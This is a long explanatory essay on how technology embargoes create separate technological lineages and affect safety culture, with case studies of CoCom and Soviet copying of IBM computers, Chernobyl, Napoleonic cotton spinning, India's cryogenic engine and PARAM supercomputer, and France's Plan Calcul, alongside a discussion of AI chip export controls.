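# Technology embargoes and the safety culture of the separate technologies they create

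## What is a technology embargo, and how could one affect safety?

A technology embargo is a government's refusal to let a technology, its parts or the knowledge behind it reach a given country. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargoes on communist countries through a committee, CoCom. Since October 2022 American export rules (the chip controls) have limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice, still open in December 2026, between bargaining with China over these controls and enforcing them more strictly.

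Governments use sanctions to make another government change its behaviour, whereas a technology embargo is meant to keep the other side less capable and need not come with any demands. The historian Tor Egil Førland made this distinction for CoCom, which he classed as economic warfare. Kline and Hwang (2021) summarise his argument in *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, a literature survey for a Georgetown University research centre, and conclude from that literature that export controls are "a delaying measure, not a permanent solution".

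An embargoed country may build its own version of what it cannot buy. If it keeps improving that version with its own suppliers, engineers and rules, it develops a separate line of designs. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a study for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Goswami argues that the main effect of technology denial may be to split the world market in this way, while rivals keep advancing.

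An embargo that splits a technology into two lineages may harm safety or improve it. A country hurrying to catch up may take shortcuts on safety, and it may never hear why foreign engineers abandoned a design it is about to try. But a country that comes second can learn from the leader's accidents before it builds. The two lineages also don't share all their flaws, so a defect that shuts down every machine of one design may not affect those of the other.

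### What an embargo blocks, and what the target does about it

Embargoes can block finished goods (a computer, a jet engine), the means of making them (a machine tool, a chip-making machine), or the knowledge of how to make and run them. A Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, made a similar division in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Its subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and all four concluded that knowledge mattered most. Selling a product seldom teaches the buyer how to make the current model, because any know-how that comes with it dates from when the maker developed it. Selling "keystone" equipment, the panel's term for the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose tools, transfers more. An exporter transfers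 the most by supplying a whole body of design and manufacturing know-how with people to explain it, which gives the buyer nearly all of current practice in a fairly short time. The panel warned that "the release of know-how is an irreversible decision", whereas a government can stop shipping spare parts at any time.

Bucy's panel was worried about military lead, but one of its observations also applies to safety. The buyer of a keystone machine gets only "point design" information, which is enough to make a particular product but doesn't include the background, the reasons or the alternatives that the designers rejected. The same must be true of anyone who takes a foreign machine apart, so they have to guess the reasons for the design choices they find.

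The effect on safety depends on how the embargoed country responds. A country that copies a foreign design inherits its safety features along with its flaws. Adapting the design to local materials and factories is riskier, because each change may remove a safety margin whose purpose nobody explained. Designing from scratch avoids this risk because the engineers know the reasons for their choices, but they must discover their own mistakes, and foreign accident reports will be less applicable to their machines. Most programmes probably combine these approaches. They also evade the embargo. Goswami lists shell companies and third-country intermediaries among the usual methods, along with new suppliers and alliances with other excluded countries.

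### Safety culture, and how it gets from one country to another

Safety culture means the habits and priorities that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when safety takes time or money. The term came out of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. That August, more than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna to hear Soviet engineers explain what had happened. INSAG, an advisory panel to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote up the meeting in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The report concluded that formal procedures were not enough without a "nuclear safety culture".

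The panel did not define the phrase until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). There it means the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure nuclear safety issues take overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Much of the document is about the difference between following good rules and caring about their purpose. Staff should ask what could go wrong before they start a task. Managers should treat a reported error as something to learn from, and should not punish people in ways that encourage them to hide the next one. Other industries have since adopted the term and used it more loosely. According to RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, there is still no universal definition, and one popular version is "the way we do things around here".

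An organisation cannot do all this alone. The IAEA panel wanted managers to bring in outside experts, research institutes to follow relevant work around the world, and design offices to seek help with unfamiliar technologies. It also expected governments to minimise "any commercial or political impediments" to international exchanges on safety. A technology embargo is such an impediment, even when it is not aimed at safety, and its effect depends on which exchanges it blocks.

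| Channel | What it carries | What cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports | Causes of failures elsewhere, and the remedies | Very little once they are public; a knowledge embargo can hold back technical detail |
| Peer review | Criticism of a plant or design by visiting experts | A knowledge embargo |
| Shared suppliers | Spare parts, service advice, warnings of defects | An embargo on goods, or on the means of making them |
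| Certification | Tests by a foreign authority, and the evidence it demands | An embargo on goods, which removes the sale that required the certificate; a knowledge embargo, where the tests involve restricted data |
| Contact between regulators | Rules, inspection methods, early warnings | A knowledge embargo, or political hostility without any embargo |
| Movement of staff | Experience that nobody wrote down | A knowledge embargo |

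The knowledge embargo does the widest damage to safety, because safety advice is itself know-how. The American Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR § 734.2* (2014) counted technology as "released" for export when foreign nationals visually inspected American equipment, when people discussed the technology aloud, or when somebody applied abroad the experience they had gained in the United States. Plant visits, meetings of regulators and jobs overseas could all involve such releases. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR 734.13* (2016) treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A government can license such contacts or write an exception for safety, but without a license or an exception, a cautious engineer has good reason to withhold safety advice.

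An embargo on goods leaves most conversation legal, but it removes the supplier, who has a commercial reason to warn every customer when a part starts to crack.

Even open access to information does not guarantee that a country will learn from another's accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was public knowledge, and the IAEA panel noted in 1986 that the designers of the Chernobyl type of reactor had made safety improvements after reviewing it. Yet in the foreword to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the agency's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because the first concerns hardware, while the second concerns operator training, the systematic study of operating experience, and the way people and control rooms work together. Design changes may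 be easier to adopt from documents than working habits are.

### Why chips are the thing to embargo in AI

In AI the embargo falls mainly on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability so far. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on one broad test. It separated the effect of training compute from that of shared technical progress and of each developer's own methods, and found that compute accounted for 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. The compute behind the best-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared technical progress made a given amount of compute only about 7.5 times as effective. Below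 the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50. An embargo on compute should therefore affect frontier models most, and it should become less effective over time at keeping developers from any fixed level of capability.

Chips are also easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. Large AI projects need thousands of them, in data centres that use enough power to be noticed. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count them. A handful of firms also control the hardest steps of production. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's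 AI compute and that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres. Few technologies could be embargoed by controlling so few companies. However, Sastry and colleagues list as a risk that controls give their targets a reason to decouple and start a separate lineage of the technology.

### Four questions, and the problem of cause

Judging how an embargo affected safety requires knowing whether the target developed the technology more slowly, whether its designs were different, whether they were less safe, and whether they were harder for outsiders to examine.

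Lag is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side reaching it. To tell how much an embargo slowed a country, we have to compare the lag with what it was before the embargo, since the country may already have been years behind. Differences in design matter because much safety knowledge applies only to particular machines. For example, a lesson about one type of valve is useless to a plant that doesn't have that type.

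Safety is hard to measure because disasters are rare, and a count of two against one doesn't show which technology is safer. The IAEA panel suggested looking for smaller signs of the underlying attitudes to safety, such as unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses to staff, the backlog of repair orders, and the time safety systems spend out of service. These figures are useful if outsiders can get them and trust them.

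That depends on outside visibility, meaning how much foreigners can learn about a country's technology, its tests and its accidents. Partial visibility can be deceptive, as it was at the Vienna meeting in 1986. The audience found the Soviet presentation frank, and it partly was. But the speakers put almost all the blame on the operators and did not mention a fault in the reactor's control rods that had been discovered at another Soviet plant in 1983. In 1992 the IAEA panel shifted much of the blame to the design, and admitted that its first account would have been different had it known about the rods. Poor visibility also distorts measurements of safety, because a country that hides its failures looks safer than it is and can seem to be getting worse when it starts to publish them.

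Governments can monitor AI development in other countries partly by tracking AI chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that nobody was secretly developing dangerous AI if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were being used for something else. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already gives rough estimates of where AI chips are, based on customs records and domestic production figures. Chips that a country makes for its own use don't appear in other countries' customs records, so an embargo that leads a country to make its own chips could make its AI development harder for the embargoing governments to monitor.

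A poor safety record in an embargoed country would not show that the embargo caused it. Governments mostly embargo states that they distrust, and many of those states were already poor or secretive. The IAEA panel found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad, because Soviet organisations did not pass such information to one another. The chairman of a later Soviet inquiry into the disaster told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's own design bureau had refused to give the inquiry data. No Western embargo prevented these Soviet organisations from sharing information with one another.

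An embargo can, however, add to secrecy at home. A country that buys forbidden parts through shell companies must hide their origin, perhaps even from its own safety inspectors. Officials may also fear that a hostile government will exploit any weakness they admit. In such cases secrecy is partly a result of the embargo, and an analyst who excludes its effects as if it were a separate cause will underestimate the embargo's harm.

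The political scientists McCormack and Pascoe urge scholars to ask how the target would have behaved without sanctions. Nobody can observe that, but some comparisons come close. One is to follow a single design under two regimes. If the same airliner has more accidents with an embargoed airline than with others, the design doesn't explain the difference, though money and training still might. Another is to follow one country before and after an embargo. This holds much of its politics constant, unless the embargo arrived with a war or a revolution, as embargoes often do. A third is to compare an embargoed industry with one in the same country that kept its foreign contacts. The simplest check is whether a bad practice predates the embargo, because if it does, the embargo cannot have started it.

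## Did the Western embargo hold back Soviet computing or change its course?

Soviet computing fell further behind American computing during the CoCom embargo, but the embargo was probably not the main cause. Historians can't easily be sure, because CoCom began in 1949, before the first Soviet stored-program computer ran in 1951, which leaves no embargo-free period to compare with. They have to rely on indirect comparisons, such as whether Soviet engineers quickly used the technology that the West failed to withhold, and mostly they did not. The gaps in the embargo did affect Soviet designs, though. From the late 1960s the Soviet government expected to save time and money by copying IBM's computers, and the two sides' machines became more alike.

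### How CoCom controlled computers

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe CoCom, which never had a treaty behind it, as a gentlemen's agreement among the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, whose officials met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies. They listed computers because both armies and businesses could use them. A member government that wanted to sell a listed computer had to ask for an exception, and Washington could take a long time to reply. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis based partly on State Department files, quotes an American official who complained in July 1969 that the United States had left some requests unanswered since the previous year.

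Approved sales often came with conditions. The seller might limit the computer's capacity, restrict where the buyer could use it and require regular reports on how the buyer used the processor time. In some cases the seller's staff worked on site, where they could also see which spare parts the buyer ordered.

The controls loosened in the second half of the 1960s. By 1967 IBM had sold 1400-series computers to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, and Washington had agreed to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe. The British wanted to loosen the controls further, and in 1968 they rejected American proposals for stricter computer controls. Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, reported that the British manufacturer ICL had sold the Soviets four System-4 installations for nearly $5.7 million. American companies complained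 that they were losing business for no benefit. In 1968 their government restricted 1,300 categories of goods that CoCom did not, and Eastern Europe could already get 1,100 of them from America's allies. Washington took a harder line after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that year, but in 1969 Congress passed a law favouring more trade with Eastern Europe.

The United States tightened its controls again at the end of the 1970s, around the time of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By then critics were also complaining that the controls of the 1970s had concentrated on products and let skills and know-how through (summarised in Gustafson, 1981, *Selling the Russians the Rope?*). The Bucy panel had made the same point in 1976, and the Pentagon responded by drawing up a list of critical technologies that covered know-how as well as goods.

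### Soviet computers before the copying

In the early 1950s Soviet engineers were close behind the leaders in computing. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) reports that their first stored-program computer, the MESM, came two years after Britain's EDSAC and was the first in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. Its engineers followed Western work mainly through journals. By 1961 they had developed almost two dozen models of digital computer, many of them one-off research projects.

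The most powerful of the domestic designs was the BESM-6, which a state commission accepted in 1967. It had many of the features of the British Atlas computer, and until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. Goodman rates the processor as roughly equal to the American CDC 3600's and much less powerful than that of the CDC 6600 of 1963–64. Slow memory and unreliable storage devices and printers held the system back further. By Goodman's count, Soviet factories built more than 150 BESM-6s between 1965 and 1977. *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026), which uses declassified Soviet files, reports that they built 17 in 1971, with half the memory customers were asking for.

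These computers did not form a single Soviet line of designs, and most models could not run one another's programs. Users repaired and modified their own machines, which sometimes left two owners of the same model unable to share software. Until the early 1970s, users wrote most programs in machine code, the numerical instructions specific to each computer, because the machines had too little memory for anything more convenient. The first Soviet attempt at a compatible family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and unsuited to office work, and Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000.

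The Soviet government caused much of the isolation itself. It restricted its citizens' travel, which blocked the personal contact that engineers learn most from, and it limited the spread within the country of the technology it did obtain. It also gave computers a low priority. Goodman estimates that Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistor version, the M-220, over about 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series computers between 1960 and 1963 alone. Transistor technology had spread quickly through the Western world, and Goodman believes the Soviet military could have had better transistor computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them.

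### The decision to copy IBM

By the mid-1960s Soviet leaders wanted computers for economic planning and record-keeping as well as for scientific calculation. This required a family of small and large models that could run the same programs, so a growing enterprise could change computers without rewriting its software. IBM had announced such a family, System/360, in 1964, and had built more than 35,000 of the machines by 1970. Meanwhile, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences was warning that the Soviet Union produced 22 times fewer computers than the United States, with 65 times less computing power.

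Officials discussed three options: concentrating everything on Soviet designs, buying the best foreign machines and copying them, or buying licences that came with documentation, equipment and software. They considered licences the cheapest and fastest. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, found that in its decree of 30 December 1967 the government planned a large expansion. It wanted 24,300 computers by 1975, with 40 new factories and 56 rebuilt ones, and it ordered more of the existing Soviet models, including the BESM-6. It set aside only 3–4 million roubles of foreign currency for samples of chip-making equipment. It also planned a new compatible family called Ryad (Russian for "row" or "series"), later the Unified System or ES. Historians have often treated the decree as the moment when the Soviet Union gave up on its own computers,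 and Cappiello reads it as a vote to move resources from domestic research to foreign licences and hardware, but the text, which became available to researchers only in 2025, does not support that reading.

By June 1969 the government had cut funding to little more than a third of what it had planned. Bodrova and her co-authors think the leadership wanted the money for new oil and gas fields, and they list shortages of specialists and software among the other reasons for missed targets. They agree with earlier historians that copying gradually pushed out Soviet designs, but lack of money had already weakened those designs.

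The choice of IBM took longer than the decree's date suggests. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* is a memoir by the engineer who ran the Ryad pilot project. In January 1967, it recounts, an official commission recommended reproducing a foreign design exactly, so that foreign software would run on it. The engineer got six months to produce a plan based on System/360. Other officials preferred to work with the French, who never produced a usable proposal. Until the end of 1969 the government also considered licences from ICL and Siemens, which were cheaper than IBM's. But the government did not provide the foreign currency in time, and political conflicts made any deal with the West unreliable.

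IBM won partly because its documents were easy to get. It had to supply manuals to customers all over the world, and Soviet bookshops already sold some of them in translation. The East Germans were also building their own copy of the System/360, and Eastern European users liked the IBM machines they had imported. Soviet engineers would have to copy IBM without its help. According to the memoir, the American embargo kept the company out of the Soviet market. Kuzminskiy, a Russian writer on computing, adds that Soviet organisations failed to get a licence for IBM's operating system in 1967, although Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi later obtained one.

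Not everyone agreed with the plan. Sergei Lebedev, whose institute had designed the BESM-6, opposed importing foreign technology. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister who had started the Ryad project, warned that System/360 was already obsolete, and he resigned in 1970.

### What copying involved

In *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), Davis and Goodman called the ES family "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. A year later Goodman used the narrower term "functional duplication". The ES computers accepted IBM's instructions and could run much of its software, but their builders used their own components and manufacturing methods. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) gives the most detailed account of how they did it.

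The engineers started with the published material on System/360, worked out what was missing and set about obtaining it. Several Eastern European countries had legally bought small and medium-sized System/360s, which came with software and the right to join SHARE, a user group whose members exchanged programs. KGB agents also "evidently" took an IBM 360 from West Germany in the late 1960s, according to Time magazine. But the CIA concluded that IBM's technical information, both public and confidential, had been more useful than studying the hardware.

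The engineers took the architecture from this material. The architecture is the instruction set, the data formats and the way the main parts connect. Patents do not protect a computer's architecture, according to another history published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum.

The ES designers could not copy IBM's circuits in the same way. IBM used hybrid circuits, a halfway stage between separate transistors and integrated circuits. The ES designers used integrated circuits modelled on the 7400 series from Texas Instruments. Their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but after problems in production they added an extra transistor to reach the same speed. American manufacturers dealt with the problem differently, using a more advanced production process.

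Microcode, the lowest layer of software, breaks each instruction into small steps that must suit the circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, so IBM's microcode was practically useless to the Soviets. There is some evidence that they tried to use it in their ES-1020 anyway, which may be why the first machines failed. They eventually wrote their own microcode.

Operating systems were easier to transfer, since they depend mostly on the architecture. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, although a Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on the ES-1020 failed. Still, the Soviets and their allies took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. They kept the commands in English, so some computer operators had to work with a dictionary.

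Storage and input-output devices were the weakest part of the family. In 1973 customers could order only about half of the devices the manufacturers had announced, and Western substitutes were often difficult to connect.

The largest of the early Soviet models, the ES-1050, illustrates a problem with learning from documents. Its circuit boards had 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for similar circuits. The CIA suspected that the Soviet designers had read enthusiastic American articles about multilayer boards and had not realised that American manufacturers had since become less keen on them, because every extra layer meant more defective boards. The ES-1050's circuits also ran extremely hot, and some of the machines barely worked at all for long periods after installation.

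The copies may have been more dangerous as well as less reliable. The CIA mentioned reports of fires at ES-1020 and ES-1022 installations, and thought the circuit-board materials might have contributed. In 1980 the Soviets were only beginning to adopt materials and practices that Western companies had used since the early 1960s to prevent such fires. It is unclear whether the embargo had much to do with this. By then Soviet factories were importing a lot of Western equipment for making circuit boards. The installations also had substandard power cabling and cooling, which resulted more from local practice than from limited access to technology.

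### How far behind were they?

Dates from Goodman and the CIA give a rough idea of how the lag changed.

| Step | West | Soviet bloc | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, late 1964 | about 6 years |
| Integrated circuits in a medium-sized computer | RCA Spectra 70/45, late 1965 | First ES models, 1972–73 | about 7 years |
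| Features of IBM's next family, System/370 | 1970–71 | Second ES series, 1979–80 | about 9 years |

The lag clearly grew fastest before the Soviets began copying IBM, though the steps are not strictly comparable. Copying did not reverse the trend. The CIA put the lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviets would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of more than 15 years. Przhijalkovskiy, in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, recalls that in 1984 the top IBM, Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi computers already used a type of large integrated circuit that Soviet industry was only planning to make in limited numbers.

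Production started slowly. In 1971 Soviet factories were supposed to build 20 ES-1020s but built five. In 1972 computers with integrated circuits made up 2% of output, and an ES-1020 cost one and a half times as much as the older, more powerful Minsk-32. Some buyers received their machines without software and could not use them. By 1979 several thousand ES computers were in use across the Soviet bloc, and Goodman thought the bloc had in effect become the world's second-largest computer company.

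### Was the embargo to blame?

Cappiello argues that Western controls and Soviet decisions together widened the gap. In her account, the easing of controls in 1966 and 1967 encouraged Soviet planners to rely on Western technology, which left them dependent on governments that could withhold it again. This is plausible, but her evidence is mainly that the Soviet decision came soon after the easing. The 1966 economic plan already included a family of compatible computers, and the commission that backed exact reproduction met in January 1967. She is more convincing on how the Soviets then ended up copying machines that IBM was about to replace.

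Lind and Mastanduno think the main cause of the gap was probably the Soviet economy's inability to develop civilian technology and absorb what it got from abroad. They note that the Soviets obtained key technologies anyway, through smuggling, espionage and purchases via third countries. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a paper for the Hoover History Lab at Stanford, also blame internal failures. They report that even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls found no substantial evidence that it was large, and that the gap did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969. That last argument is fairly weak, because the relaxation was partial and lasted only about ten years, and the Soviets had needed about seven to bring their first System/360 copies into production.

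Software is a better test, because the embargo hardly affected it. Goodman saw no effective way to deny IBM's software to the Soviet bloc, since thousands of installations around the world had it. Soviet programmers still took as long as IBM had, and by 1980 they had made no significant improvements to the operating systems. They should have progressed faster if the embargo had been the main obstacle. The CIA blamed a shortage of experienced programmers and the low morale of young ones who had to do tedious translation work.

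Countries not subject to the embargo also had trouble keeping up with IBM. By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming, and most Western European manufacturers struggled to compete even in their home markets, where they had some government protection. The Soviet lag was therefore partly a lag behind an exceptional American industry, but French and British companies, unlike Soviet enterprises, could simply buy American computers.

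There is plenty of direct evidence for Soviet failings. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, so its managers had little reason to provide printers, storage or repairs. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. A Soviet journal described an institute in Uzbekistan that had kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated. The institute's machinery ran for three hours a day when the norm was fifteen. An embargo on computers can't do much harm to users who leave their existing ones idle. Goodman thought in 1979 that the country was making more computers than it could support.

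The best evidence that the embargo mattered comes from military electronics. Philip Hanson, who wrote what Lind and Mastanduno call an authoritative study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics were partly responsible for an American lead of two to five years, though he was assessing his own programme. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Stricter enforcement would presumably have slowed them.

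The embargo probably affected chips more than software, because Soviet engineers could read IBM's manuals but couldn't learn from them how to manufacture reliable circuits. The Soviet military could put its best people and factories on a priority project, so a missing machine or process was more likely to be what held the project back. Civilian projects usually faced several other obstacles. The embargo therefore probably delayed the Soviets by a few years in some kinds of electronics, and by much less in the everyday use of computers. Lind and Mastanduno warn that China is much better at absorbing foreign technology than the Soviet Union was, so the Soviet case may be a poor guide to how a similar embargo would affect China.

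### Why the embargo led to imitation

The embargo was partial. The Soviets could get IBM's manuals, programs and a few machines, but they couldn't count on a steady supply of computers or on help from IBM. Copying IBM's architecture gave them access to software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars, and it avoided the risk of an untested design. A complete embargo might have forced them to keep developing their own designs, while with free trade they could have bought IBM computers, or licences to make them, as other countries did.

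The Soviets had good reasons besides the embargo to imitate IBM. RCA in the United States and several Japanese companies also adopted IBM's architecture, because customers could then switch suppliers without rewriting their programs. But the Soviets had to do more of the work from documents, with their own components, so the ES computers resembled IBM's much more in architecture than in circuits and manufacturing.

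Once the Soviets had chosen IBM's architecture, they found it hard to leave. The CIA expected them to follow IBM even more closely in their second series, because they had invested so much in compatible software and training. It also expected the gap in the embargo to narrow without any change in the rules, because IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into confidential microcode, which customers could not read. The CIA thought the Soviets would respond by spying on IBM itself.

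Imitation also made Soviet civilian computing easier for outsiders to understand. The CIA's analysts could compare Soviet circuit diagrams with those of Texas Instruments, and they knew what an ES computer was supposed to do because IBM had published the specifications. They knew much less about military computing. Cappiello writes that the Soviet military considered foreign designs a security risk and withdrew further into its own secret projects. Goodman wrote in 1979 that the ES family took up only a fraction of the country's known computer-making capacity, and that much of the rest was classified.

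## When does being denied a technology build a domestic industry?

Soviet engineers responded to a partial embargo by copying IBM's computers. Other countries that could not buy a technology have ended up with a working rocket engine, a modest supercomputer, or a computer company that the government eventually merged into a competitor. In the cases with good evidence, denial helped a domestic industry when the country already had capable engineers and the industry had customers for its early, inferior products, but denial was seldom enough by itself.

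### Cotton spinning in Napoleonic France

The best-measured case is France during the Napoleonic Wars. War with Britain disrupted French trade from 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from continental Europe. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that French regions that became better protected from British competition expanded mechanised cotton spinning more than other regions. The amount of protection depended on geography and the course of the war. This makes its effect easier to identify than usual, because governments normally choose which industries to protect, and those industries might have grown anyway.

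British merchants kept smuggling goods into France, but by longer routes. Napoleon's army controlled much of the northern coast, while the British navy dominated the Mediterranean, so goods increasingly came from the south. In an earlier version of the paper, Juhász (2015) reconstructed the routes from ship movements reported in a newspaper, Lloyd's List. For each French département, she calculated the shortest effective distance to London, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with the largest increases in the north.

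She then estimated the equation

S = α + δ + γ ln D + ε

for 88 départements in 1803 and 1812. S is the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants and D is the effective distance to London. The α term absorbs permanent differences between départements, δ absorbs changes that affected all of them, and ε is the error. Her main estimate of γ is 33.11, which means that doubling the distance added about 23 spindles per thousand inhabitants. A département three-quarters of the way up the ranking of distance increases should have gained more spindles than one a quarter of the way up, by about as many as the average département had in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern.

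The advantage lasted. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887.

The study measures protection from trade much more than denial of technology. Britain banned exports of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. But that ban covered every French region, before the blockade as well as during it, so it can't explain why the north grew faster than the south. Before the blockade, France still had to compete with British yarn, and its industry stayed small. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies to Britain's 18,000, although the French state had sent spies and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. The number of spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million between 1803 and 1812, as British yarn became expensive.

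The protected regions installed more machines but didn't shift towards newer types. In a blog post, *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out that French cotton was still strikingly backward around 1860, and attributes this partly to the tariffs that continued after 1815. Juhász responds to the concern about tariffs with figures showing that French cotton exports grew substantially after the war, even relative to Britain's, which suggests that some firms had become competitive.

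A comparison between regions also can't show how much the whole country gained. The United States lost much of its trade in the same years, through its own embargo and then the War of 1812. *Trade disruptions and early US industrialization* (Davis and Irwin, 2026) found that American industrial output kept growing at about its previous rate. Cotton textiles may have gained, at least for a while, but at the expense of industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding.

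### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. The hydrogen has to stay at about −253°C, and the pumps turn at around 40,000 revolutions per minute, according to the Indian space agency ISRO's page *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage*. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, India wanted such an engine for the upper stage of the GSLV, a rocket that would launch communications satellites.

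India approached several suppliers. The Indian magazine Frontline reports that Japan apparently refused to share its engine technology and that talks about an American engine failed. France offered an engine for 10 billion rupees, apparently with limits on its commercial use. ISRO was inclined to accept, but India's Finance Ministry thought the price was too high. In January 1991 India signed a contract with the Soviet Union for two engines and the technology to make them.

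The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement to restrict exports that could help a country build long-range missiles. According to *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, the United States had changed its law in 1990 to allow sanctions in such cases. Russia, which had inherited the contract, withdrew from the technology transfer in 1993. FlightGlobal reported that under a new deal Russia would supply seven flight engines and two mock-ups for ground tests.

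India therefore lost the know-how but kept a supply of the product. The Space Review states that Russia transferred no technology after 1993, but some had arrived earlier. Frontline's *Russian route* reports that ISRO's chairman, U.R. Rao, publicly cited the data and drawings India had already received as a reason for confidence.

ISRO began work on its own engine in 1994. The first flight test, on 15 April 2010, failed, according to a government answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. That October, Spaceflight Now reported that India expected to use its last Russian engine by mid-2011. The Indian engine first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, when it helped put a satellite of nearly two tonnes into orbit, the government told the Lok Sabha (2014).

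That was about 20 years after the refusal. The Space Review estimates that other countries needed eight to ten years to master the technology, which would leave roughly a decade of extra delay. The refusal probably doesn't explain all of it, because India had a small space budget, and a stock of Russian engines may have made developing its own less urgent.

### The Cray and PARAM

In the 1980s India tried to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer, to forecast the monsoon. The US government feared that India would also use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and allowed only a smaller model, the X-MP/14. In 1988 the Indian government set up an organisation called C-DAC and gave it three years to build a supercomputer.

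C-DAC produced the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It connected many transputers, British microprocessors designed for use in parallel, whereas a Cray relied on a few very fast custom-built processors. The largest version had a peak speed of about one gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations per second. That was about twice the peak speed of the machine Washington had refused, but Cray's newer machines were faster. The Y-MP of 1988 could reach about 2.7 gigaflops and the C90 of 1991 about 16. Comparing peak speeds also overstates the PARAM's performance, because programmers found it hard to keep so many processors busy at once.

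PARAM was a quick and useful response to the refusal, but it didn't put India at the frontier. Goswami's account of American supercomputer curbs starts in 1998, after India's nuclear tests, so it omits the earlier refusal and PARAM. He reports that a national programme begun in 2015 has since installed 37 supercomputers, with about half their content made in India. One of them ranked 75th in the world. More than three decades after PARAM, he concludes that India still has a long way to go.

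### France's Plan Calcul

In the 1960s, French companies could buy most American computers, but the US government withheld export licences for the Control Data 6600. France's Atomic Energy Commission wanted this computer, then the fastest in the world, for its work on a hydrogen bomb. The American company General Electric had also taken control of Bull, the main French computer manufacturer, in 1964. In 1966, President de Gaulle's government responded to both events with the Plan Calcul, a programme to create an independent French computer industry.

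The plan mainly produced a new company, CII, which never built a rival to the 6600. Its first large computer was an American design, made under licence from Scientific Data Systems. It later developed its own range, the Iris, but relied on subsidies and government orders, while most private customers could still buy from IBM. In 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in a European consortium, Unidata. Two years later the French government abandoned Unidata and arranged to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, then under American control.

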